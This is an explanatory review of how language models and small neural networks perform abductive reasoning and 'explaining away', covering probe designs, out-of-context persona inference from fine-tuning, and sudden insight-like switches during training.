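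Stronger explaining away isn't always better reasoning. If the sprinkler was off, a wet lawn proves that it rained only if nothing else, such as a leaking hose, could have wet it. Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers with a small causal model that allows for unmentioned causes, and found that people's answers generally gave such causes more weight than the language models' answers did. Some of the students' apparent weakness at explaining away may therefore be a reasonable allowance for other causes.

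### Looking for explaining away inside the network

A model might arrive at the right probability only when it has to answer, so the answers alone don't show that a "rain" hypothesis inside it weakened. The wet-grass figures suggest a way to check. The experimenter writes four stories that all begin by saying how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, and all end with the same neutral sentence. A probe reads the log-odds of rain at the end, before any question:

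| The story also says | Correct probability of rain | Log-odds (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| The sprinkler ran | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| The lawn is wet | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| The lawn is wet and the sprinkler ran | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The quantity to calculate is the interaction between the two clues:

interaction = L(wet, sprinkler) − L(wet) − L(sprinkler) + L(nothing more)

For an ideal observer, the interaction is about −2.3. It is zero if each clue adds a fixed amount to "rain", however large the amounts. It is also zero if "sprinkler" always inhibits "rain" to the same degree, because that would lower "rain" in the second story too. All four stories mention rain at the start, so any constant effect of that mention cancels out.

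The size of the interaction should also depend on how often the sprinkler runs. If it runs every other night, a wet lawn alone is weaker evidence of rain, and the interaction shrinks to about −0.7. We would not expect this particular change from an association between the words "sprinkler" and "rain".

The probe needs a control, because a distortion in its scale can create an interaction where there is none. The control can be two independent signs of rain, such as a forecast and a wet umbrella in the hall, which should give an interaction near zero. The experimenter should also train the probe on stories without sprinklers, so that it can't learn the expected answer from the mention of a sprinkler.

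To test for a causal effect, the experimenter can copy the hidden states for "the sprinkler ran" into the wet-lawn story, replacing those for a neutral sentence of the same length. The "rain" reading should fall, and the model's probability that the street beyond the fence is wet should fall from 0.71 towards 0.2. Copying the same states into a story that doesn't mention the lawn should change neither value. If the street probability changes while the "rain" reading stays the same, the network may be explaining rain away somewhere the probe doesn't measure, such as a later layer.

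Real models won't match these figures exactly, because each weights evidence and priors differently. The sign of the interaction, and how the interaction changes with the sprinkler's usual pattern of use, matter more than its size. Repeating the test with invented causes, and with the fuse, would help show whether a model is using a general method or has memorised a fact about sprinklers.

### Generating and selecting explanations

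Most of these tests name the possible causes in advance, which makes the task easier. Salimi and colleagues compared generation with selection on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. GPT-5.4 placed the correct diagnosis in its top three in 98.7 percent of cases when it ranked diagnoses from a supplied list, but in 63.0 percent when it had to produce them itself. All eleven models showed a large drop. Strict matching of disease names may explain part of it, but a supplied list clearly helps.

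On these cases, models were much better at choosing among candidate explanations than at producing them. This complicates Floridi and colleagues' view that models can generate candidates but can't properly assess them. Floridi and colleagues could reply that by assessment they meant checking hypotheses against the world, which ranking a list doesn't require.

The survey's claim that models give typical causes for typical effects also fits the latest results less well. On a test that asks for explanations of unlikely outcomes, judges preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to crowd workers' 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-4o's. Language models did some of the judging in the survey's open-ended tests, so these figures may partly reflect a preference for fluent writing.

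Long stories remained difficult for models. In a set of murder mysteries, the best model chose correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Salimi and colleagues also collected results from three earlier studies, in which median accuracy was 80 percent for deduction and 42.5 percent for abduction. The tasks differed, so this gap may reflect the tests as much as the two kinds of reasoning.

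None of these scores shows how a model reached its answer. Salimi and colleagues list basic questions that remain largely open: which attention heads are active when a model generates hypotheses and when it evaluates them, which circuits distinguish abduction from deduction, and how a network compares rival explanations. The lawn stories could help answer the first question if experimenters also ran a version that doesn't mention rain or sprinklers before the clues. A network that explains rain away only when the opening lists both causes can probably compare explanations, but may not have generated them.

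## Testing for explanations formed during training

In the lawn stories, a hypothesis about rain exists only in the network's activity and disappears when the prompt ends. Training can also build a hypothesis into the weights, the numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model (continues its training on new text) with hundreds of reports from a village where the lawns are wet every morning and the streets are dry. No report mentions sprinklers. If the model later generates text stating that the villagers own sprinklers, in response to a prompt that doesn't mention lawns, it may have formed that explanation during training.

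Hypotheses in a network's activity and hypotheses in its weights need different controls. To test activity, an experimenter can change the prompt and keep the same network. Changing the prompt can't remove a hypothesis from the weights, so testing the weights requires a second network that had the same training except for the village reports. That network might generate the claim that people in any village own sprinklers. The experimenter must also check that the training text, like the input, doesn't state the hypothesis, because a single report about a sprinkler could reveal the answer. Outsiders can't search all of a commercial model's training data, so inventing the names and facts is safer.

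### Recognising a chatbot from its description

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. To make the treatment models, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, and checked that none contained an example of the behaviour. The control models had no such fine-tuning.

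In one experiment, the model received a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved like one of the chatbots. The model then had to give its own name and describe its behavior. The conversation never named or described the chatbot, so the name had to come from training. The researchers used 100 conversations for each number of examples.

After one or more German replies, the GPT-4o treatment model called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time and Axolotl less than 1 percent of the time. With no examples, it called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time, so only the increase over that baseline is evidence of inference. The control models could not name the chatbots.

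This was the only clear success among six combinations of model and chatbot. GPT-4o did not reliably recognise Albatross or Axolotl, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The treatment models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but a model can describe the behaviour from the conversation alone.

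The other experiment moved the observations into training as well. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned treatment and control models in seven rounds, on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40 percent in the first round to over 90 percent in the last. The name "Axolotl" never appeared in these replies. The GPT-4o treatment model began 50 percent of its words with vowels after four rounds, while the control model did so only after all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

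If the treatment model learned faster because it had inferred that it was Axolotl, it should also have called itself Axolotl more often as the behaviour took hold. It did so more often than at the start in rounds one to five, but the tendency mostly fell after round two and was below its starting level from round six. The treatment model's advantage in behaviour appeared only from round four. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the earlier descriptions. A simpler possibility is that the descriptions made replying with vowel words familiar, and the name played no part. A control model trained on the same descriptions without the names would test this.

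### An inferred cause or a learned link

Imran and colleagues propose two ways in which GPT-4o could have produced the name "Pangolin". It could have inferred from the German replies that the assistant always answers in German, then recalled which chatbot does that. Or training could have stored the name and the description close together, so that German text activates both. They suggest that only a model that reasons in steps could identify which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, but they did not run this test.

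Another test is whether the network explains away the German replies when the user has asked for German at the start of the conversation. Any chatbot would then reply in German, so the replies no longer favour Pangolin, and the probability of that name should fall back towards 49 percent. If German text simply activates the name, the probability should stay near 84 percent, and might even rise with the extra mention of German.

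There is good evidence that fine-tuning creates links of this simpler kind. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. The text gave both a city and a language for a fifth of the people, but only a city for the rest, and the models had to supply the missing language. The researchers scored each model by the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, counting from 0. With real pairs, such as Paris and French, the scores were between 0 and 0.13.

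Huang and colleagues then used pairs with no causal connection, such as a person's country and the programming language the person uses. A model that picked at random among answers of the right kind would score 2 on average. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 combinations of model and type of pair, so they often learned the arbitrary links too, though less well than the real ones. Huang and colleagues call the resulting answers hallucinations. The term seems a little harsh, because the link held for everyone whose two facts both appeared in the training text. Still, because the models often learned arbitrary links, a correct answer about a new person is weak evidence that the model represents a cause.

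Pangolin is a somewhat harder case because the model learned from English descriptions and then had to recognise actual German. But any large language model can already recognise German, so linking the name to the concept of German would be enough.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what fine-tuning had changed inside a network. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and was then tested on which city it was. This is close to abduction, because the right city would explain all the distances. The researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights in one layer. These weights moved the hidden state along nearly the same line whatever the text. On this task and two others, a single direction that they trained from scratch worked at least as well as the added weights.

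A hypothesis in the weights may therefore be little more than a constant push towards a concept that the network already has. In the belief dynamics model, this kind of steering raises the prior by a fixed amount. That could explain why GPT-4o called itself Pangolin half the time when it had no evidence. It doesn't obviously explain why the rate rose after German replies. However, Wang and colleagues found one task where a constant push made a model take risks only when a trigger was present, apparently by changing the model's attention.

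Such a push may also be hard to recognise. In the city task, the trained directions had little similarity to obvious candidates, such as the difference between the network's activity for the real city's name and its activity for the codename. They also had little similarity to one another when the researchers repeated the training. Someone who searched the fine-tuned network for a known "Tokyo" direction could therefore miss a hypothesis that affects its answers.

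Behaviour learned in one domain also spreads to others fairly predictably. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a fine-tuned model shows a persona in the training domain often predicts the rate in other domains, with a linear relationship once both rates are suitably rescaled. These rates are averages over many replies, so they don't show whether the model holds the persona to varying degrees.

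### Insight-like switches in a very small network

Sudden improvement during training does not by itself show that a network has found an explanation. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can improve suddenly without any mechanism for insight.

The study compared 99 people with 99 networks. The people saw clouds of coloured, moving dots and learned from feedback which of two buttons to press. At first only the direction of movement predicted the right button. After 400 trials colour began to predict it too, but nobody told the participants. People had been right only about 60 percent of the time on the trials where movement was hardest to see, so a large improvement on those trials meant that they had started to use colour.

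The researchers counted a switch as sudden if accuracy rose more steeply than for anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this measure, 49 people and 46 networks switched suddenly. The switch came an average of 130 trials after colour became useful for people and 175 for networks, though the delay varied widely. Of the 49 people, 39 said afterwards that they had used colour.

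Each network had only two inputs, and its choice depended on whether this sum was positive or negative:

motion gate × motion weight × motion + colour gate × colour weight × colour

The researchers also added a little noise to the sum. After every trial, the same learning rule slightly adjusted the weights and gates, again with some random noise. A penalty called L1 regularisation pulled the gates towards zero, which kept the colour gate almost closed while colour was useless.

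The close match in numbers is weak evidence that people learn this way. The researchers chose the learning rate to match people's average speed, and the share of networks that switched suddenly depended on the amount of noise, from none without noise to all with enough noise. The more important result is that one gradual learning rule can produce improvement that is sudden, delayed and limited to some networks.

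### How a flat region produces a long delay

Multiplying two adjustable numbers is enough to produce a delay. Take a network whose output is a gate g times a weight w, and suppose the correct output is 1. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is

loss = ½ × (1 − g × w)²

Training changes each number in proportion to the slope of the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule is

change in w = 0.1 × g × (1 − g × w)

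change in g = 0.1 × w × (1 − g × w)

If both numbers are close to zero, both changes are tiny. The loss is nearly flat there, although the output is almost completely wrong. Starting with both numbers at 0.01 gives:

| Training step | g and w (equal) | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
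| 40 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.002 |

The output seems to barely improve for the first thirty steps, and then most of the improvement comes in the next twenty. But g and w grow by about 10 percent per step even during the first thirty. Starting them at 0.001 would delay the improvement by about 24 more steps, so small random differences in starting values can make similar networks improve at very different times. If the output depended on a single weight, with no gate, it would improve fastest at the beginning and reach about 0.65 after ten steps.

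This also explains what Löwe and colleagues call "silent knowledge". Their penalty applied only to the gates, so noise could build up a large colour weight behind a closed gate without affecting behaviour. In the two-number example, a gate of 0.01 grows to about 0.13 in one step if the weight is 1.2, but only to 0.011 if the weight is 0.01. When colour became useful, the average size of the colour weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others. When the researchers gave new networks the larger weights in advance, the share that switched suddenly rose from 46.5 to 70.7 percent.

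The penalty can also stop the gate from opening at all. According to the update equations of Löwe and colleagues, the colour gate grows, leaving noise aside, only if

colour input × colour weight × error > penalty strength

Their colour input was about 0.22 and their penalty strength 0.07. The colour weight must therefore exceed about 0.32 even when the error is 1, and be larger when motion already supplies part of the answer. An average weight of 0.4 is close to this limit, which is probably why many networks never switched. Stronger penalties made switches rarer and later. With a milder penalty, or none, the networks improved sooner and did not show the same mixture of delays and failures.

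It is unclear whether the brain has anything like this penalty. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025), people did a similar task before and after a 20-minute nap. Afterwards, 86 percent of those who had reached N2 sleep, a deeper stage, discovered the colour rule, compared with 56 percent of those who had stayed awake. The researchers had predicted a benefit from lighter sleep but did not find one. A feature of the brain recordings also predicted who would discover the rule, but its connection with regularisation is indirect.

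### Hidden progress in transformers

Transformers can also improve suddenly after a long delay. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss plateaued, then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network had already learned the easiest part, copying the first number, but tended to repeat the same output everywhere else. Its attention gradually shifted towards the right numbers during this period.

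The researchers then intervened during training. Multiplying the attention to the right numbers by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing it lengthened the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they started training with the attention weights from a finished network, but not when they started with the finished MLP. This is good evidence that slow learning of attention caused the delay. They also found repetitive outputs and similar hidden states early in training in two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, but this doesn't show that the same mechanism produces sudden improvements in those models.

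### From sudden improvement to a jump between hypotheses

A sudden improvement shows only that performance changed faster than before, not that the network held rival hypotheses or dropped one of them. Löwe and colleagues' small networks learned only that a colour goes with a button, which doesn't explain anything about the dots. The networks that switched suddenly also didn't fully abandon the old strategy. Their average motion gate fell to 0.2 by the end of training but did not close, so motion could still affect the choice.

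Some researchers think that sudden insight does involve dropping hypotheses. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* (Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck, 2026) simulates an agent discovering a hidden rule for sorting cards. Once one rule explains the evidence well enough, the agent removes the alternatives from its model without needing new data, and its behaviour and confidence change abruptly. The simulation shows that removing hypotheses could produce an insight, but the small networks produced similar behaviour with no hypotheses to remove. So it is risky to infer from a performance curve that a learner eliminated hypotheses, as *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) does for people who became abruptly more efficient after finding their first solution.

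An experimenter can stop training at any point, unlike an abrupt change within a growing prompt or in a rat that discovers a rule. If we stop training the two-number network at step 45, its output stays at 0.36. The intermediate state was brief only because training continued. For a larger network, the experimenter can save copies throughout the fast period and test each one on cases where the old and new explanations imply different answers, such as dots whose colour and movement call for different buttons. If the change was gradual, the preference should shift a little from copy to copy, whereas after a jump each copy should clearly favour one explanation, however closely spaced the copies are.

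The experimenter can also restart training several times from a copy saved before the improvement, each time with different random noise. If the improvement always comes at about the same step, most of the preparation was already in the saved weights. If the timing varies widely, later noise mattered more. Either result would help explain the delay, but neither would show whether the network eliminated a hypothesis. To test that, the experimenter could make the old rule correct again after the improvement and measure how quickly the network returns to it. A network that kept the old rule behind a nearly closed gate should recover it much faster than one learning it from the beginning.
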